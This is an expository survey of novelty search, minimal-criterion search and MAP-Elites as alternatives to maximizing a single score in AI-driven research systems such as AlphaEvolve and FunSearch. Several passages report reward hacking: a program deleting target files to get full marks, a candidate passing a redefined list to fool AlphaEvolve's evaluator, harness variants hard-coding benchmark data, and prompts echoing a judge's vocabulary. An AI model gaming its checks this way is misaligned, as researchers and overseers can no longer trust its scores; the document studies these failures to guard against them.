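# Quality-diversity and novelty search as alternatives to maximizing a research-value score

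## Research-value scores and what goes wrong when they are maximized

Novelty search and quality-diversity (QD) search are two families of methods for exploring a large space of possible solutions. They come from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that borrows variation and selection from biology. A conventional search scores the solutions it finds and keeps building on the highest scorers. Novelty search instead favors solutions that differ most from earlier ones, and QD search collects solutions that differ from each other and are each good of their kind. The difference now matters in practice for automated research, where language models propose thousands of programs, designs and hypotheses and the system uses a score to choose which ones to develop further.

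AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs, is an example of this. Its user supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and a function that scores any program the system produces (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*). *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using the problem of joining 50 points with as many links as possible without closing a loop of three or four links. The scoring function runs a program, counts the links in the network it produces, and deducts a penalty for forbidden loops. A language model then reads some of the better-scoring programs and writes altered versions. The function scores these too, and the better ones are used in the next round. The cycle can go on for days and through tens of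 thousands of programs.

Each program here is a candidate, meaning anything a search proposes and scores. The scoring function is the evaluator. In other systems the evaluator is a simulator or a second language model. The number an evaluator returns is a research-value score when the system uses it to represent how good or valuable a candidate is.

The remaining terms come from biology. Fitness is the score when it is used to decide which candidates get descendants. The population is the set of candidates the search can currently build on. A parent is a candidate that the search alters to make a new one, and the alteration is a mutation. In older evolutionary algorithms a mutation was typically a small random change, whereas in AlphaEvolve a language model is given the problem description and rewrites code. Selection pressure is how strongly the search favors high scorers, which depends,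 for example, on how many candidates compete for one place.

Suppose someone drops the language model and edits the network directly, adding or removing one link at a time and keeping every change that raises the score. Eventually, no single change will raise it further. The network is then a local optimum, and it may still score far below the best possible network.

### What the score stands for

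Mathematics offers the cleanest research-value scores, because an evaluator can often check exactly whether a construction obeys the rules. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) calls acceptance by a reliable verifier strong evidence, but acceptance does not show that a result was worth having. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved the best known solution on 23 of them, "in a small way", and matched it on 36. Some of the small improvements concern lower-order terms of a formula, which earlier work had not tried to optimize. One construction that was not the best available gave Terence Tao and the other mathematicians the starting point for a better one and for a separate paper. In both cases the score was the size of the set, which gave no indication of which result would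 lead to further work.

Some engineering problems use simulators as evaluators. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, studied searches for programs that schedule database transactions, plan data transfers and serve language-model requests, with simulated throughput or cost as the score. Such a score differs from real value wherever the simulator omits something a real system needs. For example, one top-scoring scheduler had placed only 3 of its 300 transactions.

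Maximizing a benchmark score is a problem because the tasks are finite and the search sees their results repeatedly. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search over agent harnesses, the code and instructions that surround a language model and let it act. One variant scored a perfect 100 on all three measures of a code-security benchmark, on 30 tasks where the original harness had a combined score of 46.7. That result was an artifact, and other variants had hard-coded the crash distribution of the tasks used for the search.

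There is usually no experiment or code to run for a hypothesis or paper idea, so systems often rely on a language model's rating instead. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that a revised prompt raised the share of outputs whose reasoning a judge model passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, mostly by adopting the judge's favorite vocabulary, while precision in identifying defects did not change. According to *The Calibration Turn*, complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack cheap, low-noise evaluators. Systems would have to rely on ratings most in these fields, which makes this weakness a problem for science at large.

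### Three causes of the Goodhart effect

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the loss of the statistical link between a measure and the goal it stands for, caused by optimizing the measure.

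An imperfect score does not always mislead selection. In Wahi's example, an evaluator that adds the same constant to every candidate's true value is wrong about all of them but still ranks them perfectly. Errors cause problems when they are larger for some candidates than for others, because selection then favors the candidates whose scores are inflated. In automated research, this happens for three reasons that need different remedies.

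Chance is the mildest of these problems. If 200 programs of equal merit take a benchmark whose results vary from run to run, the winner will be the luckiest. If merit varies too, the winner is probably both good and lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as score = true value + random noise. When the two parts are normally distributed with equal variance, luck accounts on average for half of the winner's lead over the average program. AlphaEvolve users face a similar problem. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, one mathematician could not tell whether a good result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". With this kind of noise, the highest scorer is still the program most likely to be best, but its score is too high. Running the evaluation again on fresh data reveals the excess.

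El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage from maximizing a noisy score depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. When such errors are frequent enough, selecting harder can lower the true value of what is selected, not merely fail to raise it. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that Goodhart's original law does not seem to be about chance error. That is fair as history, but the effect is still real for a search that keeps the top scorer.

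A link can also hold over the ordinary range and break at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand, so the relation between measured speed and storm damage changes just where the damage is worst. In another of their cases, which is closer to research, someone fits a simple formula to data from a region where the more complicated terms are too small to notice. Selecting on the formula's output then leads toward the region where those terms dominate. Repeating the measurement doesn't help, because the formula gives the same wrong answer every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this kind of error to extrapolating and chance error to interpolating, and considers the break at extremes harder to anticipate because the ordinary range shows no sign of it.

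An exploit is a candidate that scores high through a fault in the evaluator without doing the intended task. The forum post *Reward hacking and Goodhart's law by evolutionary algorithms* recounts a well-known anecdote from the field. A test compared each program's output with target answers stored in text files and assigned higher fitness to smaller differences. After several generations, perfect scores appeared because one program had deleted the target files, and without them the test gave full marks to that program and all the others.

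Wahi points out that keeping the high-scoring outputs is enough to concentrate a search on the evaluator's mistakes, even if no program intends to exploit them. Putting the evaluator's code out of reach does not reliably prevent this. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluation function, yet one of its candidates passed that function a new kind of list with a redefined length. In an evolutionary loop, the fault also spreads to later candidates, because high scorers become parents. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about systems that evolve the design of AI agents, where every descendant of a design can inherit the exploit built into it.

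Odd-looking winners are sometimes genuine, though, and a reviewer who rejected everything suspicious would lose them. The same forum post describes an evolved solution to a signal-routing problem that seemed to contain too few rules to work. The experimenters expected to find a bug in the fitness calculation, so they tested the solution on every possible case. It passed them all because it used the order in which the logic engine applied its rules.

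Selecting from more candidates makes it more likely that an exploit is among them, even if exploits are rare. If one candidate in a thousand is an exploit, ten independent draws have about a 1% chance of containing one. Oved and colleagues took 8,000 independent samples per task, and at that rate a sample of this size would be practically certain to contain an exploit. A rule that keeps the top scorer will pick the exploit if its score beats the legitimate ones.

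In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimization passes the point where it starts to do harm. They used small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, where they could compute both the true reward and the imperfect one that the agent maximized. As optimization grew stronger, performance on the true reward fell below an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. The environments and reward functions were randomly constructed, so this figure is not an estimate for research systems, but it does show that the decline is common without being inevitable.

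### Deception

A score-driven search can fail even when the best-scoring candidate is exactly what the researcher wants, because the search may never get near it. This happens when the score rises along a path that leads away from the goal, which researchers in evolutionary computation call deception. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), the fullest early account of novelty search, illustrates it with a woven finger trap. Pulling your fingers apart looks like progress toward freeing them, but the trap loosens only if you first push them together. A score based on the distance between the fingers would fall when you make the one move that works. That move is an example of a stepping stone, a candidate with a modest score that leads to something much better.

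Scores for research problems can mislead a search in the same way. One participant in the AlphaEvolve study wanted to slice every edge of a geometric object with as few flat cuts as possible. Most changes to a program left the number of cuts unchanged, so a plain count gave the search almost no guidance. Partial credit for slicing most of the edges was the natural fix, but the participant warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". A program that slices nearly all the edges may use an idea that can never slice them all. The team suggested keeping the partial credit and setting a high penalty for missed edges. Partial credit can also work very well. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of touching cylinders, a score based on distances led to a faster and more successful search than a count of touching cylinders. Whether a smoother score helps or misleads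 the search depends on the problem, and a researcher may not know which until the search has run.

### Better climbing and better protection

Novelty search and quality-diversity search both keep a varied archive, a store of past candidates from which the search draws parents, though they do so in different ways. For automated research, this raises the questions of whether keeping many different candidates reduces the damage from a faulty score, and how much extra computation it takes. Oved and colleagues found that one proposal in an archive-based search used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) as one fresh sample from the model.

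The literature often conflates two benefits, which makes the first question easy to answer too quickly. One is escape from local optima, which lets the search reach higher scores than it otherwise would. The other is resistance to a wrong score, which means the results are valuable even though the evaluator has faults. Lehman and Stanley's wording makes the two easy to confuse. They define a deceptive problem broadly, as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not solve in reasonable time, and they attribute the difficulty to the objective function itself. That description covers the finger trap, where the final goal is right and only the route to it is misleading. A reader could easily take it to cover the deleted target files too, where the scored goal is wrong.

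Eight years later, Lehman (2019) separated the two problems in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*. A fitness function can fail to specify the task, as when Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for forward motion and evolution produced tall rigid bodies that toppled over. Or the function can be correct but hard to optimize because it has many local optima. For a misspecified function, Lehman suggests using human judgment during the search, along with the usual practice of patching the function and running again. The paper discusses quality-diversity search separately, as a way to generate varied test situations that might reveal hidden flaws in a trained system.

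Advocates of quality-diversity search usually argue that it reaches higher scores. *AI-GAs* (2019) describes how a type of solution stuck at a local optimum can give way to another type that the search developed elsewhere. Georgiev and colleagues saw something related with AlphaEvolve, where runs that used only the strongest language models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones as well. They suspect that the cheaper models' different, generally poorer ideas added useful variety. This is decent evidence that variety helps a search reach higher scores, but not that higher scores reflect greater research value.

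The two benefits can conflict. In the test with the target files, a program that matched most of the target text, and that no small change could improve, was at a local optimum of the score. The program that deleted the files had the highest possible score. A method better at escaping local optima would, if anything, have reached the deletion sooner. Protection would have to come from the archive, where programs that really did part of the task might survive after the exploit appeared, and a person or an independent test could still find them.

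## Novelty search: rewarding difference and ignoring the score

Novelty search is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm except that it selects parents for behaving differently from anything the search has produced so far, not for their score. Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced the method in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, and their 2011 paper that uses the finger trap contains the best-known tests of it. Because selection ignores the score, an exploit gains no descendants from its inflated score, but the search also loses its most obvious guide toward the goal.

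### The algorithm

1. The researcher chooses a descriptor, the measured features by which candidates count as alike or different. For a robot in a maze, this can be the point where the robot stops.
2. The algorithm runs each new candidate and records its descriptor.
3. It computes the candidate's novelty score, the average distance from its descriptor to those of its k nearest neighbors in the current population and the archive.
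4. It picks parents by novelty score and mutates them.
5. It adds a candidate to the archive if the novelty score exceeds a threshold, then returns to step 2.

In symbols, the novelty score of a candidate x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ is the nearest neighbor of x, μ₂ the second nearest, and so on. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15. Take k = 2, an empty archive, ordinary straight-line distance and four robots that stop at these points:

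| Robot | Stops at | Two nearest neighbors | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | B at 1.00, C at 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | (0, 1) | A at 1.00, C at 1.41 | 1.21 |
| C | (1, 0) | A at 1.00, B at 1.41 | 1.21 |
| D | (3, 4) | B at 4.24, C at 4.47 | 4.36 |

Novelty search favors D. If the exit were at (0, 3), a search that scored robots by closeness to the exit would favor B, which is 2 units from it, over D, which is 3.16 units away.

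D loses its advantage once other robots stop near it. If two of its offspring stop at (3, 5) and (4, 4), D has two neighbors at distance 1 and its novelty score drops to 1.00. Now suppose A, B and C have left the population and a new robot stops at (0, 0). Compared only with D and its offspring, the new robot would have a novelty score of 5.33, although the search has already reached that point. If the archive contains A and B, the new robot's nearest neighbors are at distances 0 and 1, and its score is 0.5. The archive therefore discourages the search from returning to places it has already visited.

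In novelty search, the archive mainly records where the search has been. Parents come from the population, and a useless candidate can enter the archive if it is different enough. Archives such as that of MAP-Elites instead keep the best scorer of each kind. The rule for entering a novelty search archive varies. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, describe a threshold that rises when too many candidates get in and falls when too few do. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, added candidates at random with a probability of 2%.

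### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on two simulated mazes with dead ends close to the goal. A neural network steers a robot that has six sensors that measure the distance to walls and four that indicate the rough direction of the goal. The search must find a network that drives the robot to the goal within a fixed time. It uses NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections.

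The score was a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal, so a robot stuck in a nearby dead end scored well. On the medium map, a robot had to weave through a harder passage to outscore robots stuck in dead ends. On the hard map, the search had to pass through much lower scores to reach the goal. Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT 40 times per map with each of three ways of choosing parents: by novelty, by score and at random. They kept all other settings the same. A run could use up to 250,000 evaluations, each a single robot's attempt, and succeeded if a robot finished within five units of the goal.

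| Parents chosen by | Medium map: runs solved | Medium map: average evaluations | Hard map: runs solved | Hard map: average evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 (successful runs) |
| Score | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

The paper reports three successes for score-based search on the hard map in one place and four in another. Either way, following the score was no better than choosing parents at random. Random selection failed on nearly half of the medium runs and most of the hard ones, which shows that novelty search does more than search at random.

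A second experiment used a two-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible in 15 simulated seconds. The descriptor was the position of the robot's center of mass, sampled every second. Over 50 runs, walkers produced by novelty search covered 4.04 meters on average, compared with 2.88 meters for score-based search. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 meters, and the best from score-based search covered 6.8.

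Lehman and Stanley designed the hard map to be deceptive, so results on it don't show how often real problems are deceptive. Experiments by Gomes and colleagues with simulated swarms of small robots give some idea of how much tasks vary. When seven robots had to gather in one place, the score was not deceptive, and novelty search only matched score-based search. In a harder task, five robots had to share a charging station that held one robot at a time. Score-based search came close to the maximum in 10 of 30 runs and found no workable solution in another 10. Novelty search with a well-chosen descriptor consistently reached high scores.

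Methods that still use scores can also do well in deceptive mazes. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) splits the score into parts, such as the reward a robot collects in each quarter of the maze, and applies lexicase selection, which picks each parent by going through the parts in random order and keeping only the best candidates on each. With 16 or 64 parts, this outperformed MAP-Elites in the maze domain without any explicit measure of diversity. So the maze results are good evidence against selecting on one number for closeness to the goal, but weaker evidence for abandoning scores.

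### Why ignoring the goal can reach it

The main argument for novelty search is that it does not discard odd candidates for scoring badly, and some of them may turn out to be stepping stones to better ones, though the search cannot identify which in advance. For the walking robot, the first novel behaviors are different ways of falling over. Once the search has tried the easy falls, staying up for a few steps is new, and eventually the remaining new behaviors include walking.

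This depends on the number of possible behaviors being limited. Infinitely many networks can steer a robot into the same corner, but they all have the same descriptor, so only the first few count as very novel. The walls and the laws of motion limit which other behaviors are possible. NEAT starts with small networks, which can produce only simple behaviors, so those come first. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (Doncieux and Laflaquière, 2020) reports that even in a bounded space, selecting for novelty favors candidates that move a long way in descriptor space, and so favors lineages that are good at producing change. The archive itself converges to an even spread over the space, according to *BR-NS* (2021), so in a closed maze it also covers the goal.

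Advocates of novelty search make a much larger claim. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that ambitious goals lead searches into dead ends, and notes that technology, mathematics and art advance without a single fixed goal. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2012) describes an example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like. Users evolved an image of a skull in 74 generations. When the researchers made that skull the target of an automated search using the same evolutionary algorithm, 20 runs of 30,000 generations each failed to reproduce it.

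The skull result shows that resemblance to a picture can be a poor guide to reaching it, but not that a search without a goal would find a skull if someone needed one. The users weren't trying to make a skull, and they could have ended up with any of a vast number of other recognizable pictures. They also chose at every step, so the search had a signal of quality even though it had no target. The argument from mathematics has a similar gap. The field as a whole may have no fixed goal, but individual mathematicians work toward particular theorems and reject proofs that fail.

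### Where it fails

Novelty search usually fails on the hard map once two of the outer walls are removed. A robot can then drive off into empty space, where every slightly different heading ends at a new point, so robots can earn novelty without getting better at navigating mazes. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs. Score-based search did no better, solving it in 2 of 100.

A long descriptor doesn't always hurt the search. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per attempt, giving a 400-dimensional descriptor, and the search still solved the enclosed hard map without a significant loss of performance. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest this is because a robot's earlier positions in that maze are strongly correlated with its final one, so the additional numbers add few new ways to be different. On the medium map, where the correlation was weaker, a descriptor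 with eight positions did worse than one with only the final position. The pattern reversed in a third, star-shaped maze, and they could only speculate about why.

Descriptor features unrelated to the goal do more harm. In one of Kistemaker and Whiteson's tests, a candidate was a set of four points on a 100-by-100 grid, and the search had to move the first point from one corner to the opposite one. With only that point in the descriptor, the search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. When the descriptor also included two irrelevant points, 21 of 70 runs failed to reach the goal within two million evaluations, and with three irrelevant points, 29 failed.

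Gomes and colleagues saw the same thing in the charging task. Their simple descriptor was the number of surviving robots and their average energy, to which they then added average speed and distance from the charging station. The search could vary these two added features without keeping any robots alive, and nearly all the regions it explored had one survivor or none. The best scores fell significantly.

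A descriptor can also leave out too much. Kistemaker and Whiteson folded their grid so that pairs of positions counted as identical. When the paired positions had the same prospects, the average number of evaluations fell to 27,427. Folding the grid the other way made the starting corner match the goal, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. Lehman and Stanley used the score itself as the descriptor, which treats all robots at the same distance from the goal as alike, and solved the hard map in 11 of 40 runs.

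The person who chooses the descriptor supplies much of the knowledge that would otherwise come from the score. *Agent Spaces* (2021) objects that the exploration, the diversity and the final reward all rest on the practitioner's beliefs. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest that finding a good descriptor may even be as hard as solving the problem. The method still has an advantage, because a designer can know which features matter without knowing which values of those features lead to the goal.

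Novelty search does not refine what it finds, even with a suitable descriptor. If a robot reaches the goal by a clumsy route, the search rewards a better route only if it looks new. Lehman and Stanley suggest passing promising results to an ordinary optimizer. *Novelty Search Employed into the Development of Cancer Treatment Simulations* (Tsompanas, Bull and colleagues, 2021) compares a mixture of novelty and score with score alone for designing simulated drug carriers. With a moderate or low weight on novelty, the mixture was ahead for roughly the first four generations, but after ten generations the score-only search had the better designs. The test was small, with three starting populations of 20 candidates, but its result fits the expected pattern.

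### Keeping anything that is good enough

Minimal-criterion search adds a limited quality requirement to novelty search. In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), Lehman and Stanley observe that organisms only have to survive and reproduce, and that evolution finds many ways to do so. In their version of novelty search, a candidate that fails a minimum requirement gets a novelty score of zero. All the others compete on novelty, so a candidate that barely passes can beat one that passes easily. Some variants also drop the novelty score. *Selecting for Selection* (2021) describes a rule under which every candidate above a fitness threshold reproduces.

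*Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (2020) evolved houses for a game resembling The Sims. The population's average fitness was 0.033 under pure novelty search, compared with 0.162 and 0.139 in two versions with a minimum requirement. Leaving out the requirement lowered the fitness of the best houses much less than the average, so pure novelty search still produced decent houses, along with a great many bad ones.

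Setting the bar is awkward. Gomes and colleagues point out that if no candidate in the first population passes, selection is effectively random, and if the bar is too high, most mutations of a passing candidate fail and waste evaluations. Their remedy is a bar that starts at the lowest possible score and rises:

new bar = old bar + S × max(0, v − old bar)

Here v is the score at a chosen percentile of the current population and S sets how quickly the bar moves. The experiments used the median and S = 0.25. If the bar is at 0.2 and the median score is 0.6, the new bar is 0.3. A candidate that scores 0.9 then has no advantage over one that scores 0.31 unless it is also more novel. In the charging task, this repaired the damage from the two irrelevant features, as did a weighted sum of 75% novelty and 25% score. Both methods restore some selection for higher scores, and the rising bar adds more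 as the population improves.

A search can use a minimum requirement instead of a descriptor or novelty archive. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017), mazes and the agents that solve them evolve together under such a requirement, called a minimal criterion. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Its system, AC/DC, creates models by merging existing ones and evolves them alongside a set of tasks. One filter removes merged models that write gibberish, because they could otherwise match the right answer by accident. Another removes tasks that no model in the population can solve.

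### Novelty search with an unreliable evaluator

Pure novelty search is attractive for automated research because a faulty score can't direct the search. The program that got full marks by deleting the target files would not be selected for its score. It would get descendants only if its behavior counted as different, which it might, since novelty measures can be gamed too.

Novelty search still needs a way to recognize success. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley checked whether each robot had finished within five units of the goal, and that check could not be wrong. Novelty search also suits a research system with an exact verifier, if the route to a solution is unknown and the descriptor keeps the search within bounds. A system that relies on a language model's rating has no exact check. If it runs novelty search and then picks the candidate with the highest rating, it selects on the score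 at the end instead of throughout the search. If one candidate in a thousand is an exploit, a run as long as the average for the hard maze would contain about 35 of them, and one of them could well have the highest rating. Novelty search gives partial protection, because exploits don't become favored parents and multiply during the search.

Human judgment can supply the missing signal. Woolley and Stanley let a person choose promising robots in the maze tasks, then used short bursts of novelty search to generate varied descendants. This solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone. But people tire quickly, so a typical session of choosing by eye lasts only 10 to 20 generations. Judging a hypothesis also takes far longer than watching a robot in a maze.

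A minimum requirement takes fewer resources, but how well it protects against exploits depends on how many legitimate candidates can meet it. If 99 legitimate candidates and one exploit pass, the exploit is one of 100 eligible parents, but if the bar is so high that only one legitimate candidate passes, the exploit is one of two. A high bar on a faulty score recreates much of the original problem. A requirement that tests something the score leaves out works better. In the study by Oved and colleagues, the scheduler that placed only 3 of its 300 transactions would have failed a rule that every transaction must be placed, however good its score. Such rules catch only the failures that someone has thought to forbid.

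## MAP-Elites and the archives used in AI-driven discovery

A rising minimum score gives novelty search some pressure toward quality, but it applies the same minimum to every candidate. MAP-Elites, the best-known quality-diversity algorithm, makes candidates compete on score only with similar candidates. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) illustrates this with robot design. A conventional search returns the fastest robot it finds, while MAP-Elites keeps the fastest it finds for each combination of height and weight, such as tall and heavy or tall and light. AlphaEvolve and similar systems have borrowed this kind of archive, though mostly for a different purpose.

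### How MAP-Elites works

The researcher chooses a score and a descriptor, then cuts the range of each descriptor feature into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell, and a cell holds at most one candidate, its elite. The basic version runs like this:

```
divide descriptor space into cells; start with an empty archive
repeat until the budget runs out:
    if this is one of the first G rounds:
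        child = a random candidate
    else:
        parent = the elite of a filled cell, picked at random
        child  = a mutated copy of parent
    s = score of child
    d = descriptor of child
    c = the cell that contains d
    if c is empty, or s is higher than the score of its elite:
        put child in c and discard the old elite, if any
return all the elites
```

In MAP-Elites, the score only determines whether a new candidate takes over a cell. The algorithm chooses parents without regard to score, so it is as likely to pick the worst elite in the archive as the best. An elite keeps its place until a better candidate turns up in the same cell, however far scores have risen elsewhere.

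MAP-Elites is simpler to run than novelty search. Its archive is also its population, and for each candidate it looks up one cell instead of finding the nearest neighbors. Mouret and Clune also consider its behavior easier to predict, because the regions that novelty search favors keep changing as they fill up.

Some cells usually stay empty. A robot with a certain height and weight may be impossible, or the search may never find one. The algorithm can't build a candidate to fit each cell, because features such as energy use are unknown until the robot runs.

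### Coverage, best score and QD-score

Coverage is the share of cells that contain an elite, ideally counting only cells that a candidate could fill. The best score is the highest score of any elite, and it is the only measure a conventional search cares about. The QD-score adds up the scores of all the elites. *GAE* (2026), which describes a system for evolving scientific programs, writes it as a sum over the filled cells:

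QD-score = Σ f(elite of cell c), for every filled cell c

where f is the score. The total rises when the search fills an empty cell or improves an elite. It never falls as long as scores can't be negative, because an elite leaves only when a better one replaces it.

Suppose a search evolves programs that plan delivery routes, each scored from 0 to 100 (the scores here are invented). The descriptor consists of program length (short, medium or long) and running time (fast, medium or slow), which gives a three-by-three grid. The first two programs are random.

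| Step | Parent | Cell of the new program | Score | Outcome | Cells filled | Best score | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | short, fast | 30 | fills empty cell | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | none | medium, medium | 50 | fills empty cell | 2 | 50 | 80 |
| 3 | short, fast (30) | short, slow | 20 | fills empty cell | 3 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | medium, medium (50) | medium, medium | 45 | rejected | 3 | 50 | 100 |
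| 5 | short, slow (20) | long, slow | 70 | fills empty cell | 4 | 70 | 170 |
| 6 | long, slow (70) | short, slow | 35 | replaces the 20 | 4 | 70 | 185 |

The archive then looks like this:

| | Fast | Medium speed | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 30 | – | 35 |
| Medium length | – | 50 | – |
| Long | – | – | 70 |

In step 3 the search keeps the worst program so far because it has no other short, slow program. That program is a stepping stone, since it later produces the best one in the archive. A search that always built on its top scorer would have kept mutating the program that scored 50. In step 4 the search discards a program that outscores two of its three elites because it doesn't beat the 50 in its own cell.

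Coverage at the end is 4 of 9 cells, or 44%, if all nine can be filled. The QD-score of 185 is less informative on its own, because an archive with nine elites that each score 25 would reach 225 even though its best program is much worse. Smaller cells also tend to raise the QD-score, so two algorithms have to be compared on the same grid.

### What the early tests found

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on a small pattern-recognition task. A neural network classified each of the 256 patterns that an eight-pixel retina can show by whether both halves contained an object. The score was the percentage of correct answers. The descriptor consisted of connection cost, which rises with the length of the network's connections, and modularity, meaning how cleanly the network splits into separate groups. MAP-Elites divided each feature into 512 intervals.

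Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with a conventional evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and an older quality-diversity method, running each 20 times with the same number of evaluations. MAP-Elites had the best coverage. It also did best on two measures that compare each elite with the best candidate any run had found for that cell, one counting empty cells as zero and the other ignoring them. More surprisingly, its best candidates scored higher than those of the other methods, including the conventional algorithm, which optimized only for that score. Mouret and Clune think this is because the retina task is deceptive. They published the paper as a preliminary draft and planned to redo the experiments, so the exact margins matter less than the direction of the result.

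The ancestry of the elites suggests how the archive helped. Most elites had a parent from a nearby part of the grid, and none of those sampled had a parent from more than halfway across it. Over many generations, though, lineages covered long distances and passed through regions quite unlike the one where they ended. Mouret and Clune also cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better elites for individual cells than separate searches devoted to each cell.

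These tests used scores that the experimenters trusted. The results are evidence that an archive helps a search reach higher scores, which is the less disputed of the two benefits.

### The main variants

MAP-Elites grew partly out of novelty search with local competition, which Lehman and Stanley proposed in 2011. Mouret and Clune explain that making butterflies compete on speed with bacteria, bears and badgers does not help find the fastest butterfly. Novelty search with local competition rewards a candidate for its distance from its 15 nearest neighbors and for how well it scores relative to them, and it needs no grid. However, candidates then compete on these relative scores across the whole population. A candidate slightly better than its neighbors can lose to one in another region with a larger lead over its own neighbors, whereas MAP-Elites would keep both.

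The researcher also has to choose the grid's cell size. Quite different candidates compete for one place when cells are large, but the search takes longer to fill small ones. Mouret and Clune's hierarchical version of MAP-Elites starts with large cells and subdivides them after a set number of evaluations.

Unstructured archives have no grid. A typical rule accepts any candidate whose descriptor is farther than some minimum distance from all the stored ones. A closer candidate is accepted only if it outscores its nearest neighbor, which it then replaces. The archive can therefore spread through a descriptor space whose bounds were not set in advance.

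Grids become impractical when the descriptor has many features. Ten features with ten intervals each make 10 billion cells, so a search that produces a few thousand candidates would rarely put two in the same cell. Candidates would then rarely compete, and the archive would keep nearly all of them, good or bad. A variant called CVT-MAP-Elites instead spreads a fixed number of points, say 1,000, evenly through descriptor space and assigns each candidate to the nearest point. The number of cells then doesn't depend on the number of features.

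### FunSearch: islands and clusters

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, the predecessor of AlphaEvolve, keeps a varied archive without using MAP-Elites. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a grid with three values per dimension such that no three points lie on a line. A language model wrote functions that ranked the points. A fixed program then went down each ranking, adding every point that didn't form a line with two points already in the set, and the size of the final set was the function's score. In eight dimensions, 4 of 140 experiments found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known.

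FunSearch divides its programs among islands, which are populations that develop independently. Each begins with a copy of the user's starting program. To write a new program, the system picks an island at random, draws two programs from it, and shows them to the model in order of score as versions 0 and 1. The model writes version 2, which the system adds to the same island.

On each island, FunSearch groups programs into clusters according to their scores on the separate test inputs. If one program scores 20 and 45 on two inputs and another scores 18 and 47, both average 32.5, but they belong to different clusters. So the descriptor here is made from the scores themselves. Unlike a MAP-Elites cell, a cluster keeps all its members, and clusters on an island compete with each other. The chance of drawing cluster i is

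P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T), with T = T₀ × (1 − (n mod N)/N)

where sᵢ is the cluster's average score, n is the number of programs on the island, and the sum runs over all the island's clusters. The temperature T controls how strongly the choice favors high scores, with lower values favoring them more. It falls steadily as programs accumulate and jumps back to T₀ after every N programs. Within the chosen cluster, FunSearch prefers shorter programs.

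The formula can heavily favor high-scoring clusters, unlike the random choice in MAP-Elites. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives defaults of T₀ = 0.1 and N = 30,000. If the score is the size of a single cap set, different scores are at least one point apart. Even when T is at its highest, a cluster one point ahead of another is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be drawn. With scores like these, each island builds almost entirely on its top-scoring programs, and most of the variety has to come from having several islands.

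Every four hours, FunSearch deletes all the programs on the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, then restarts each of those islands with the top program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare this to ending experiments that are stuck and giving promising ones more time. The resets also spread high scorers quickly. If one of the ten default islands finds a program that the other nine can't match, that island always survives, and the program's descendants occupy all ten islands after about four resets, or 16 hours, on average. In MAP-Elites, a high scorer can displace only the elite of its own cell, although its mutated descendants may take others.

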